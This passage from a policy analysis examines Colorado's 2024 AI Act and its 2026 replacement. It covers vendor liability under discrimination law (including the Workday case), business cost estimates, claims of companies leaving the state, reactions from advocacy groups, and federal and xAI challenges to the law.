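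The working group's rule treats the applicant no worse than Colorado law treats most other injured people, but she still bears the loss. The draft allows deployers to carry insurance but doesn't require it. Requiring it would have solved much of the problem without making developers pay for their customers' faults.

### Whether discrimination law reaches software vendors

All of this assumes that the applicant can sue the developer. Under section 1706.5, a developer "may be held liable for a violation of existing law", so existing law has to apply to the developer. If it doesn't, the $80,000 in the example becomes zero, even though the employer used the tool as advertised.

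The applicant could argue that the working group must have thought developers were liable, or it would have had no reason to limit their liability to intended uses. The developer could answer that the draft creates no new right to sue. The 2026 law makes the applicant's argument a little easier, because the Colorado General Assembly dropped the words "for a violation of existing law" from that sentence.

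The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act's definition of an employer doesn't mention an employer's agents. The Act does forbid anyone, employer or not, to aid or abet a discriminatory employment practice. But a vendor could argue that it can't aid discrimination it doesn't know about.

The closest comparison is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Job applicants allege that Workday's software ranked them, and sometimes rejected them automatically, in ways that disadvantaged people because of race, age, disability and other characteristics. Workday argued that it wasn't their employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explained that the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because employers had plausibly given Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Being an agent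 was enough because federal employment laws count an employer's agent as an employer, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI Driven Hiring Tools*. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) added that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability and that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported the theory that Workday was an agent.

This doesn't apply straightforwardly in Colorado, whose definition lacks the agency wording. Colorado's Act more clearly allows aiding and abetting claims, but the *Mobley* court dismissed such a claim under California law, along with the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Byte Back.

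On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, reported her view that under California law an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. She also let people outside California bring claims under that state's law, because they alleged that the screening took place in Workday's California operations. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reported that at a hearing earlier that month, she had called Workday's objection to California law "odd" because its logic would subject the company to "the laws of all 50 states", which would include Colorado's. Fellows (2026) wrote in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that the case remains "far from a final merits decision".

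On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to deny the applicants class status and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argued that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. It also said that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

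Under the proposal, Workday couldn't claim that its customers had used these features in an unintended way, because it sells them for comparing applicants with job openings. A court dividing the fault would consider the customers' settings and the role of their recruiters, which might leave Workday with a small share. These facts would also affect whether Workday counted as an agent. A vendor whose software rejects people automatically looks more like an agent than one whose score a landlord only glances at.

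Under the proposal, a rejected Colorado applicant should have a letter describing the tool's role, and she could ask for the name of the tool and its developer. That would give her an advantage over the people suing Workday. The company argues that "there is no evidence" that its features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined the age claim. A Colorado applicant would still have to prove discrimination, which often takes data on many applicants. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it.

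## The case for the proposal from business and the governor

In May 2025, business groups helped defeat Senator Rodriguez's first bill to amend the 2024 Act. On May 5, 2026, a Senate committee heard his bill to replace the Act along the lines of the proposal. Nobody testified against it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists twelve witnesses in support, ten who wanted amendments and one neutral. The committee passed the bill 5–0.

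Polis and the business groups argued that the 2024 Act put vague and expensive duties on too many companies, and that people would keep useful rights if those duties were removed. Polis pointed to the notices, corrections and human reviews that Coloradans could still get, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Coltrain and Klamann wrote that he had also worried that strict rules would put the state at an economic disadvantage.

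### Who welcomed the draft and who settled for it

Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist who had opposed Rodriguez's August 2025 bill, was the draft's most enthusiastic business supporter. He told Coltrain and Klamann that the 2024 Act would have affected all of the dozens of companies his firm works with. He called the Act's reporting requirements and broad definitions "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses" and said the draft was "much more surgical".

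Hospitals and school executives also testified in support. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* reported that groups representing hospitals and educators found the new framework more workable than the 2024 Act. But the proposal gave most hospitals a broad exemption and let schools use their existing procedures, so their support is weak evidence about how the full set of duties would work for a landlord or a bank.

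The Colorado Technology Association, which had wanted revisions in March, testified in support of the bill in May.

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce took an "amend" position, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) and the official record. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* reported that the Chamber "expressed support", perhaps because the testimony of its president, Loren Furman, was warm. She called the agreement "a monumental task", the Kiowa County Press reported. She told the committee that the agreement balanced the interests of businesses and consumers and kept Colorado "a place where companies want to do business". By then the bill gave companies sixty days to cure a violation instead of the proposal's ninety, so a request to amend the bill wasn't necessarily a complaint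 about the proposal.

### What business wanted changed

The business groups had set out their demands long before the working group met. Champoux (2024), in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, presented a list of demands to the legislature's task force on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, the Chamber and TechNet. The March 2026 proposal met most of these demands.

| Request in December 2024 | The March 2026 proposal |
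|---|---|
| Clearer definitions of a high-risk system, a consequential decision and a substantial factor | New definitions and more exclusions |
| A clearer definition of algorithmic discrimination | No separate definition; existing discrimination law applies |
| A right to complain to the attorney general instead of a right to appeal | Human review, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| A chance to cure violations | Ninety days for most violations |
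| No duty to report discrimination to the state | Duty removed |
| A start date in 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Clearer or narrower rulemaking powers for the attorney general | Required rules on explanations, and a general power to make others |

#### Vague standards

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought lawmakers could hardly define AI without "regulating all of consumer software". It made this argument to the task force in a letter, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), and treated the Act's long list of excluded technologies as an admission of the problem. (The letter bears the date December 17, 2025, which must be a mistake, since the task force had finished its work by that February.)

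The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* that the Act gave no guidance on how much an AI system had to assist in a decision to be covered. It warned that an employer might be liable for using software to filter out incomplete job applications. This overstates the problem, because the Act covered a system's assistance only if that assistance could alter the outcome, and the exclusion for narrow procedural tasks would probably have exempted a check for missing pages.

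Still, companies would have had to guess which of their tools could have changed a decision. The proposal's test isn't much easier to apply, so its exclusions probably reassure companies more than the test does.

Reason Foundation also objected that the Act covered disparate impact, when most discrimination cases in Colorado require proof of intent. Polis had made a similar complaint when he signed the Act. The proposal addresses this objection more fully, because companies would be liable for discrimination only under laws that already apply to them.

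#### Appeals

Companies and schools warned that appeals would overwhelm their staff. This is hard to assess because nobody could know before the Act took effect how many rejected applicants would appeal. The warning is most plausible for an employer that rejects hundreds of people for each job, and less plausible for a bank that turns down a few mortgages a week. The working group's proposal limits appeals to what is "commercially reasonable", which suits this difference between businesses.

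#### Companies that only buy software

Suppose a retailer with sixty employees buys a program that ranks résumés. Under the 2024 Act, it would have needed a risk program and a yearly impact assessment for a tool that it didn't build and might not be able to test. Under the proposal, it would have to give a notice, send some letters and keep some records. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, since the retailer might have done little more in its assessment than repeat what the developer had told it.

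Burrows said the draft would help small and medium-sized businesses in particular. The benefit is clearer for medium-sized businesses, because the 2024 Act already had an exemption for small deployers. Small companies that build AI tools had no such exemption, so they would gain more than small deployers.

#### Certainty

In early 2026, companies didn't know whether to pay for a risk program that the Act would require on June 30 or wait for lawmakers to repeal the requirement. Passing the proposal would end that uncertainty. It would give companies less certainty about what their explanations must include, because the attorney general's rules wouldn't be due until December 31, 2026, one day before the new law took effect.

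### Estimates of what the Act would cost

The Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that studies Colorado's economy, published the most detailed estimate of the 2024 Act's cost. The study names no outside funder. The institute used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to estimate the Act's effects on the state in 2030 under various assumptions.

| Assumption | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
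|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Personnel departments' costs rise by $99.4 million across all industries | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

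The venture capital figures come from a 2018 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of investment in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The institute expected Colorado's economy to grow by $28 billion in 2026. At $10,426 of venture capital per $1 million of GDP, that growth would bring $292 million in new investment, and a 17 percent cut would remove about $50 million of it. The higher figure, 39.6 percent, was the drop in the average amount European companies raised per deal.

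The comparison with Europe is debatable, because GDPR covers nearly all handling of personal data, while the Colorado Act covered certain decisions in eight fields. The institute's estimate of 30,359 lost jobs depends on a much more doubtful assumption, that the technology sector's whole contribution to the state's growth would fall by roughly the same 40 percent. This assumption made the estimated job losses forty times as large, but the European study doesn't show that a sector's growth falls as much as its funding per deal.

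The largest estimate, about 40,000 jobs, assumes that costs would rise by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. The institute called this assumption "highly conservative" and said it had chosen the figure partly because data were limited. It didn't add up what notices, assessments and appeals would cost a typical company, so the model can't show whether the Act would raise costs by 1 percent.

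The assumption also covers whole industries, including insurers and banks that the Act exempted under certain conditions. The institute lists using computers and audiovisual aids in class among the teachers' tasks that the Act would likely affect, but this isn't a decision about anyone's access to education.

The estimate for personnel departments is easier to take seriously because it starts from what employers spend on personnel technology. It then assumes this spending would rise by 10 percent, the top of the range the institute considered reasonable.

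The study mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so it doesn't count any benefit to people whom the Act might have protected from discrimination. It also can't show how much the proposal would save, because companies would still have to pay for notices, explanations, records and some reviews.

Others repeated the larger numbers without these qualifications. An opinion column, The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), cited the $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs as "one estimate". Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited the 40,000 jobs. They also used the institute's method to estimate that similar rules nationwide could lead to 92,000 fewer jobs by slowing small businesses' investment in AI.

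Crenshaw and Richards also wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado, and calculated that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs from a decline of that size. But the institute hadn't projected that decline. It took the 1 percent from a study of Florida, which it described as resting "solely on an empirical assumption", and asked what would happen if the same decline occurred in Colorado.

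They also had survey evidence. A third of small business owners said they would scale back their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. This is a reason to take the complaints about cost seriously, though owners may act differently than they expect once they learn what a law requires.

### Whether the Act drove companies out of Colorado

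In April 2026, more than 230 business and community leaders warned in an open letter that "the foundation of Colorado's technology and business leadership is deteriorating", according to Axios' *Colorado leaders warn of a "deteriorating" business climate* (2026). Polis also signed the letter, though PYMNTS later reported that he had told The Wall Street Journal that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving.

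The letter cited a new report from the Colorado Chamber's research foundation. The foundation counted 98 cases since 2019 in which a company moved operations out of Colorado, expanded elsewhere or passed the state over, including 27 in 2025 (Colorado Chamber of Commerce, *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States*, 2026). The foundation linked the 98 cases to more than 13,600 lost jobs. The researchers used news reports, company filings and layoff notices, and recorded a company's reasons only when news reports gave them.

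The Colorado Sun's columnist took this report as a sign that the AI law had "helped instigate a Colorado tech-exodus". The Chamber's announcement of the report refers more generally to taxes, regulation, the supply of talent and friendlier business climates elsewhere, and doesn't mention the AI law. Texas was the most popular destination, with 21 companies, but California, which has its own rules on automated decisions, was second with ten.

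The Colorado Sun found that some of the 98 cases had nothing to do with Colorado's laws. Denver-based cheesemaker Leprino Foods had closed an old plant in California and shifted its production to Texas. Meyer Burger, a solar company, dropped plans for a factory in Colorado Springs after a major customer went bankrupt. State officials responded to the Chamber's report by counting 160 companies that had chosen Colorado since 2019 with the help of a tax credit and expected to create nearly 43,000 jobs. Those jobs are projections, and neither count includes both arrivals and departures.

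Colorado lost 11,700 jobs in 2025, its first annual loss since 2010 apart from the pandemic. But the timing doesn't clearly link the state's troubles to the AI law. Colorado fell out of the top ten in CNBC's ranking of states for business in 2023, before the Act existed. It dropped to 16th in 2024, the year Polis signed the Act, and returned to 11th in 2025.

The Act could have done harm before it took effect, since investors plan ahead. Dan Caruso, a telecom entrepreneur who often speaks for the letter's signers, told The Colorado Sun that the "cumulative effect" of legislation and rhetoric was sending investors to other states, and he also complained about housing and land-use rules. Rachel Beck of the Chamber's foundation said businesses struggled with the volume of proposed laws. These are plausible explanations for a bad reputation, but they don't show how much of it came from the AI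 law. A comparison of investment in Colorado and similar states before and after May 2024 would be better evidence.

### What Palantir said about its move

Palantir, a data-analysis company that was Colorado's largest public company by market value, became the main example of the Act's damage. On February 17, 2026, it announced on X: "We have moved our headquarters to Miami, Florida." It offered few other details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). The company didn't answer questions from the Miami Herald (2026) about why it had moved or how many employees would go.

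Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, linked Palantir's exit from Colorado to the state's AI law. She wrote in Complete Colorado's *Palantir’s sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026) that the company "made no bones about what prompted the move". As evidence, she cited a sentence that she attributed to Palantir's 2025 annual report. It said that Colorado had passed an AI law "which mirrors language and several provisions appearing in the EU AIA", meaning the European Union's AI Act.

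That sentence compares two laws and doesn't mention the headquarters. Companies use annual reports to warn investors about laws that might hurt their business, whether or not they plan to move. Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025 also warns about California's privacy law and European rules on data and cybersecurity.

Goodland was more careful than Rutledge and wrote in *Polis Backs New AI Framework To Replace Controversial 2024 Law* only that a departing technology company had cited the law "as a cause of concern". The Sum & Substance reported as fact, without giving a source, that Palantir had left "because of the 2024 AI law".

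Other explanations for Palantir's move are also guesses. The company had faced protests in Denver over its work for federal immigration authorities, and the Miami Herald noted that Florida has stronger anti-protest laws. J.J. Ament, president of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that Palantir had come from California in 2020 looking for lower costs and a friendlier environment, and he saw its departure as a sign that Colorado had become less competitive.

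Moving to Florida wouldn't have freed Palantir from the Act, which applied to any developer or deployer doing business in Colorado. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that state AI laws bind national companies "no matter where they're headquartered". Palantir might still have wanted to leave a state whose politics it disliked.

It's also unclear how many jobs Colorado lost. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Polis, who learned of the move from the announcement, believed as many as 600 people worked directly or indirectly for Palantir in the state. The new headquarters was a suite in a co-working space near a shopping mall, so most of those workers probably hadn't moved there by February.

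### Critics who wanted fewer duties

Some technology groups thought the replacement would still require too much of companies. Andrew Wood of TechNet warned that explaining adverse decisions could force companies to reveal proprietary information, The Sum & Substance reported. He wanted them to disclose only the categories of personal information behind a decision, not where that information came from. But the proposal already lets companies withhold trade secrets, and Wood's change would make errors harder to fix. A renter who learns that a tool used her "eviction history" needs to know the source of the record to get it corrected there.

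Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network, another industry group, objected to a clause that would end the cure period after three years. He called the period a "critical Band-Aid" for small developers adjusting to the most comprehensive rules in the country. Rodriguez had pushed for the clause in the bill, so Onumah was objecting to what happened to the proposal in the legislature.

Chamber of Progress had a more basic objection to the 2024 Act that applies equally to the proposal. It thought lawmakers should police discrimination sector by sector instead of regulating a technology, because a company could avoid the Act's duties by discriminating offline. The proposal, for example, would require a landlord to explain a rejection based on a score but not one based on instinct.

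Senate President James Coleman, who sponsored the bill with Rodriguez, told the committee that people wouldn't let a human being "operate without standards of recourse" and shouldn't let a machine do so either. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the bill gives no recourse to a renter whom a landlord rejects on instinct. A better answer is that a faulty tool can repeat the same mistake across thousands of applications, and applicants may never find out unless the company has to tell them.

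## What consumer, labor and civil rights groups said

At the same hearing on May 5, 2026, public-interest groups split over the bill to replace the 2024 Act. The ACLU of Colorado and several disability, health and education groups supported it. Consumer Reports, two labor groups and Towards Justice, a nonprofit law firm for workers, wanted changes. None of these groups asked the committee to reject the bill, although it repealed protections that some of them had defended for two years.

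### What the groups valued in the 2024 Act

Thirteen groups endorsed parts of the Act in *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a set of slides that appears to date from late 2024. They included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, Towards Justice, Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology, EPIC and TechEquity Action. The groups liked the Act's broad definition of covered systems, its direct notices, its impact assessments, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They also liked the right to learn the principal reasons for a decision and to appeal it to a human.

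The March 2026 proposal kept the rulemaking power, dropped the impact assessments and weakened the rest.

These groups valued impact assessments because they made companies look for problems first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued after the August 2025 delay that assessments put a "proactive duty" on companies, which otherwise might do nothing until someone came forward. A company with thousands of scores can check whether a tool marks down a particular group of renters, which a single renter with a low score can't do.

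The coalition defended the broad definition because people often don't know that software was used to evaluate them. A company that decides its own tool isn't covered sends no notice, and nobody outside can challenge that decision. The coalition cited New York City's law on hiring software, which applies only to tools that replace or dominate human judgment, and said employers had almost totally ignored it. The proposal's test covers many more tools than New York's, but companies would still make the first decision about whether their tools are covered.

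Even so, the coalition thought the 2024 Act was too weak. Labor and consumer groups had opposed the original version of the bill, and the coalition wrote that it "still didn't land where we think it needs to be". It wanted a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, because discrimination law doesn't generally excuse companies that were careful. It also wanted individuals and district attorneys to be able to sue.

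The coalition also asked for explanations that people could act on. It noted that Minnesota's privacy law lets people learn what they could have done to get a different decision. Under a similar rule, a renter might learn that she would have qualified with $300 more in monthly income, not just that her score was too low.

By July 2025 the groups were asking for less. Consumer Reports wrote a brief, *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law* (2025), with the Colorado AFL-CIO, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the ACLU of Colorado and Towards Justice. They asked legislators to reject any delay and make only "narrow changes", and would now accept more resources for the attorney general instead of a right for individuals to sue.

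They also wanted to remove the presumption that a company following the Act had taken reasonable care. EFF agreed because it feared the presumption would make it harder for people to prove discrimination. The Act applied the presumption only when the attorney general sued, so the direct risk to individuals was probably small. The proposal removed the presumption, but also the duty of care.

### Who supported the bill, and how strongly

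Anaya Robinson, the ACLU of Colorado's public policy director, was the first witness on May 5. Robinson called the bill "an important step" toward helping people "understand how the systems shape outcomes" in major decisions, Axios reported. In those remarks, Robinson praised the notices and explanations but didn't address the loss of the impact assessments, which the ACLU of Colorado had defended as a member of the coalition.

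The General Assembly's record also lists supporters from the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, the Colorado Education Association, the Community Economic Defense Project and the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. Robinson and two of these witnesses, Marissa Molina and Adam Fox, had served in the working group, so they were partly defending a deal they had helped make.

Fox, of the Consumer Health Initiative, told senators that all sides had made concessions and that changes from outside the group "may disrupt the balance". Westword reported his testimony in *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, reported that supporters generally gave the same warning. They had reason to worry, since the August 2025 deal had collapsed overnight. But the warning applies equally to any part of the draft, good or bad, so it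 doesn't address criticism of a particular provision.

Unions were less comfortable with the bill. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology (PART), a coalition of labor, consumer and civil rights groups, was "cautiously optimistic" when the sponsors introduced it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). After the bill passed, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, speaking for PART, called it "a good first step" and told The Colorado Sun that there was now "a path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination and other harm.

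The Colorado AFL-CIO made developer liability a priority in the 2025 special session, arguing that developers "should be held responsible for the harms the systems cause". Developer liability under the March 2026 proposal is narrower than the joint liability in Senator Rodriguez's August 2025 bill.

The AFL-CIO was harsher when it spoke on its own. Its executive director, Dennis Dougherty, told the House Judiciary Committee on May 8 that the bill "may be the best we can do right now". He added that it didn't properly protect workers and shouldn't be "a model for other states", according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. Polis called the bill "a model for the rest of the country" when he signed it six days later, The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) reported.

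Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted yes "because some regulation is better than none". He complained that the debate had been about keeping Colorado competitive, when the industry seemed more interested in helping employers cut jobs. He also thought politicians across the country avoided regulating AI because they feared that technology donors would campaign against them.

If the bill failed, the stricter 2024 Act was due to take effect seven weeks later. But Attorney General Weiser had agreed in April to suspend enforcement of the Act because of a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, so Mabrey had some reason to think that without the bill, no AI law would be enforced.

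The House passed the bill 57–6 and the Senate 34–1. Among the public-interest groups, EFF had come closest to outright opposition when it said, before the working group finished, that it opposed weakening the Act or delaying it further. EPIC criticized the bill after it passed but didn't call for a veto.

### The main objections and the answers to them

#### No duty to prevent discrimination

Robert Lindgren of the Colorado AFL-CIO objected that workers would have fewer protections without the 2024 Act's risk analyses, impact assessments and reports, The Sum & Substance reported. Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute wanted both developers and deployers to audit their systems and report the results every year. The 2024 Act didn't require developers to do annual audits.

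Supporters replied that discrimination would still be illegal. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* emphasized that developers and deployers could both be liable under existing law. This partly answers the coalition's complaint that a duty of care was too lenient. But the bill doesn't require anyone to check for discrimination, and no one can be held liable for it until it is discovered.

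Representative Jennifer Bacon, a sponsor, said it was more important for developers to explain their systems to the companies using them than to the attorney general. That makes sense for instructions and known limitations, since the employer or landlord is the one who can act on them. These explanations help less with bias that the developer has never tested for.

#### No individual right to sue

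Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, predicted a flood of complaints and said the attorney general's office "is not resourced" to handle them. He and Mabrey both asked for a private right of action. EFF compared Illinois and Texas, whose laws give residents similar rights over their biometric data, and argued that people in Illinois benefit far more because they can sue.

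Weiser had raised a similar concern about his office in 2025. The bill's defenders could reply that the 2024 Act had no private right of action either, so consumers weren't losing one. Consumers also kept the right to sue under discrimination law. Business groups had fought hard to keep private lawsuits out of the bill, and insisting on them might have ended the talks.

This still leaves a gap for people whose complaint isn't about discrimination. A right to sue would help a borrower whose lender ignored her request to fix a wrong income figure, but it would be less help to someone who never received a notice and doesn't know a tool was involved.

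#### Human review when "commercially reasonable"

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC described the rights after an adverse decision as "limited", with human review available only "in some cases". The coalition had warned in 2024 that a company with discretion over its disclosures could effectively opt out of the law. A company that decides for itself which reviews are commercially reasonable has similar discretion, at least until the attorney general challenges it.

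Business groups responded that unlimited appeals would overwhelm schools and employers. They had originally wanted to replace appeals with complaints to the attorney general, so consumer advocates kept some right to appeal by accepting the limit. The advocates also gained a definition of meaningful human review, which the 2024 Act lacked. The definition should make reviews better for the people who get them, but it also makes each review more expensive, which gives companies a stronger argument for refusing one.

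#### The cure period

Labor groups asked the sponsors to remove the cure period. Jade Kelly, president of a Communications Workers of America local, said it stripped workers and consumers of one of their main protections against discrimination. Her description isn't quite right, because the cure period doesn't delay a worker's claim under discrimination law. Dougherty said the cure period would keep the state from holding bad actors accountable, which is closer to the text of the proposal.

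Bryan Leach, chief executive of the Denver shopping app Ibotta, thought companies should have a chance to fix a problem they might not know about before facing fines. Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist in the working group, told Colorado Politics that start-ups founded in two years would need the same chance, because they might not know which disclosures applied to them.

Rodriguez took a middle position, wanting the right to cure to expire in 2030 so that it wouldn't be "an eternal get-out-of-jail-free card". As introduced, the bill also required the attorney general to report on cure periods starting in January 2028, which would give lawmakers some evidence before the right expired.

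In 2024, the coalition had suggested a better compromise, which would have allowed a cure only for accidental violations that affected fewer than 100 people and that the company couldn't have discovered through reasonable diligence. This might have covered a start-up that misread an unclear rule and sent a few defective letters, but it would not have covered a landlord whose system failed to send 300 explanations.

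#### Health care

EPIC complained that many industries likely to use these tools were exempt. It didn't name the industries, but the broadest exemption covers hospitals, clinics and health insurers. The Colorado Hospital Association answered that health care is already highly regulated and that patients have extensive protections "regardless of the technology used".

Patients gained some protection from another law that year, House Bill 26-1139, which requires human oversight of insurance coverage decisions, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*. So an insurer can't leave a refusal to pay for surgery entirely to software. But that law is about coverage, and a clinic could also use a score to decide which patients get into a diabetes program. The exemption would free the clinic from explaining the score's role to a patient it turned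 away.

### Why Rodriguez sponsored the replacement

Rodriguez openly criticized the bill. He told the Senate committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" and that people would only be told that an automated decision had taken place. He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying, which he joked could have built the Capitol its own ballroom. He also said that the Trump administration had chosen a different direction on AI.

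After Polis signed the bill, Rodriguez was more critical of his 2024 Act. He said it "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

Lobbying doesn't fully explain his retreat. In August 2025 he had already proposed dropping risk programs and annual impact assessments in exchange for joint liability, but large technology companies refused. By May 2026 he had less leverage, because the threat of the Act taking effect had helped get businesses to negotiate, and the suspension of enforcement had made that threat much weaker. He may have preferred a modest law that the attorney general was willing to enforce over a stronger one that was going unenforced.

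In March, Rodriguez had said his core values were that people know about the decision and have a chance to correct it, and the bill also kept these. He said that someone who loses out on housing or a job because of automated technology deserves "to know what criteria went into that decision", but the bill doesn't expressly require a company to give its criteria.

After the final vote, Rodriguez said, "Everybody lost and everybody won." He had argued earlier that a compromise was probably a good one if everyone was unhappy with it. But labor groups had the more serious complaint. They had lost the duties that made companies check for discrimination, while the remaining business complaints were mostly about trade secrets and how long the right to cure would last.

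Rodriguez told reporters he hoped they wouldn't have to cover the same fight again next year, according to the Miami Herald, but Mabrey has promised to bring the fight back. All three main sponsors of the 2024 Act, Rodriguez, Titone and Rutinel, put their names on the law that replaced it, as did Senator Baisley, the Republican who had tried to repeal the Act in 2025.

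## The federal case against state AI rules

On December 11, 2025, while the working group was still negotiating, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws and criticized Colorado's by name. Four months later, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, and the Justice Department joined the suit. They objected to some of the same provisions as Polis and the business groups, but they mainly argued that the law would make AI less truthful.

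### The December 2025 order

In his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump argued that American companies must be free to innovate if the US is to lead other countries in AI, and that fifty different sets of state rules get in the way. Seyfarth noted that he expressed particular concern for start-ups. Trump also accused some states of regulating business outside their borders.

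Trump applied the argument about truth directly to Colorado, writing that the state's law "banning 'algorithmic discrimination' may even force AI models to produce false results". If a warehouse used software to predict which applicants can lift heavy boxes all day, accurate predictions would probably put more men than women near the top. On the administration's view, a developer worried about the Act would raise the women's scores until the gap closed, which would make the scores false.

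The Act didn't require that, because it covered only "unlawful" differences, and federal employment law generally lets an employer keep a test that disadvantages one group if the job requires the test and no equally good one would do less harm. The worry is still partly fair, because a developer can't be sure how a court would judge its test, and closing the gap may be cheaper than defending the test. But some gaps come from mistakes. If the software ranks women lower only because the warehouse used to hire mostly men, correcting the scores makes them more accurate.

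The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The secretary of commerce had to publish an evaluation of such laws and withhold certain federal funding from states that keep them, according to *Executive Order Seeks to Preempt State AI Laws* (Scace, 2025). Trump also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

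Colorado's leaders objected more to the threat to the state's funding than to the criticism of its AI law. Before the order came out, Weiser wrote to congressional leaders that he was dismayed by the threat, but he conceded that the law had much room for improvement, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). Polis, who had at first supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, told Axios (*Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*, 2025) that he was encouraged that Colorado could get its law right with a new bill in 2026.

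### Why the order could not void the Act

An executive order cannot stop states from passing laws, although KUNC's headline described one "banning states from creating cumbersome AI laws". A president can direct federal officials, but only the Constitution, a treaty, a statute passed by Congress, or an agency rule authorized by Congress can override a state law. Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws, so the Justice Department had to persuade a court that Colorado's was unconstitutional or conflicted with an existing federal law.

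The funding threat has a similar limit, because Congress controls federal spending and the Commerce Department generally needs statutory authority to add conditions to a grant. Even a lawful cut would leave the state law in force, although the state would lose federal money by keeping it.

Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center (*E.O. Ignores that U.S. Constitution Preserves States’ Role as First Responder*) argued that states had to act because Congress would not pass protections and the administration was gutting the federal consumer agencies. Westword reported that state lawmakers from both parties planned to keep passing AI laws despite the executive order.

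### xAI's six claims

xAI makes the chatbot Grok. On April 9, 2026, it sued Weiser in federal court in Denver and asked the court to stop him from enforcing the Act against the company. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Grok as a high-risk system under the Act, because customers can use it to screen résumés or help process mortgages. Each violation could cost $20,000.

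#### Free speech and Grok's answers

xAI's central claim is that building a chatbot is a form of speech. It argues that choosing training data, writing a model's instructions and filtering its answers are editorial decisions, much like designing a video game or arranging a social media feed. To meet the duty of care, xAI would have to retrain or constrain Grok, and users would no longer get its unaltered answers. The company also argues that the Act took sides, since it restricted some differences in treatment but allowed efforts to increase diversity. Colorado had a less restrictive option, in xAI's view, because existing laws already prohibit discrimination.

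Some of xAI's evidence has little to do with the Act. In one example, a blogger told four chatbots that he needed gas for his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a station 100 feet away. Only Grok answered "Drive", and xAI attributed the other answers to "some form of eco-bias". The Act didn't regulate advice about errands, and the other chatbots may have overlooked that he needed the car at the station to fill it.

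The speech claim is weaker for the decisions the Act did cover. A state can forbid an employer to post a "men only" sign, even though the sign is made of words, because the state is regulating hiring. A court might treat a résumé score the same way. xAI has a better argument about general chatbots, since retraining Grok to treat job applicants differently might also change its answers to everyone else.

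#### Free speech and the disclosures

xAI attacked the required disclosures separately, because the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak. The Act would have made the company describe its efforts against algorithmic discrimination to customers and the public, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general.

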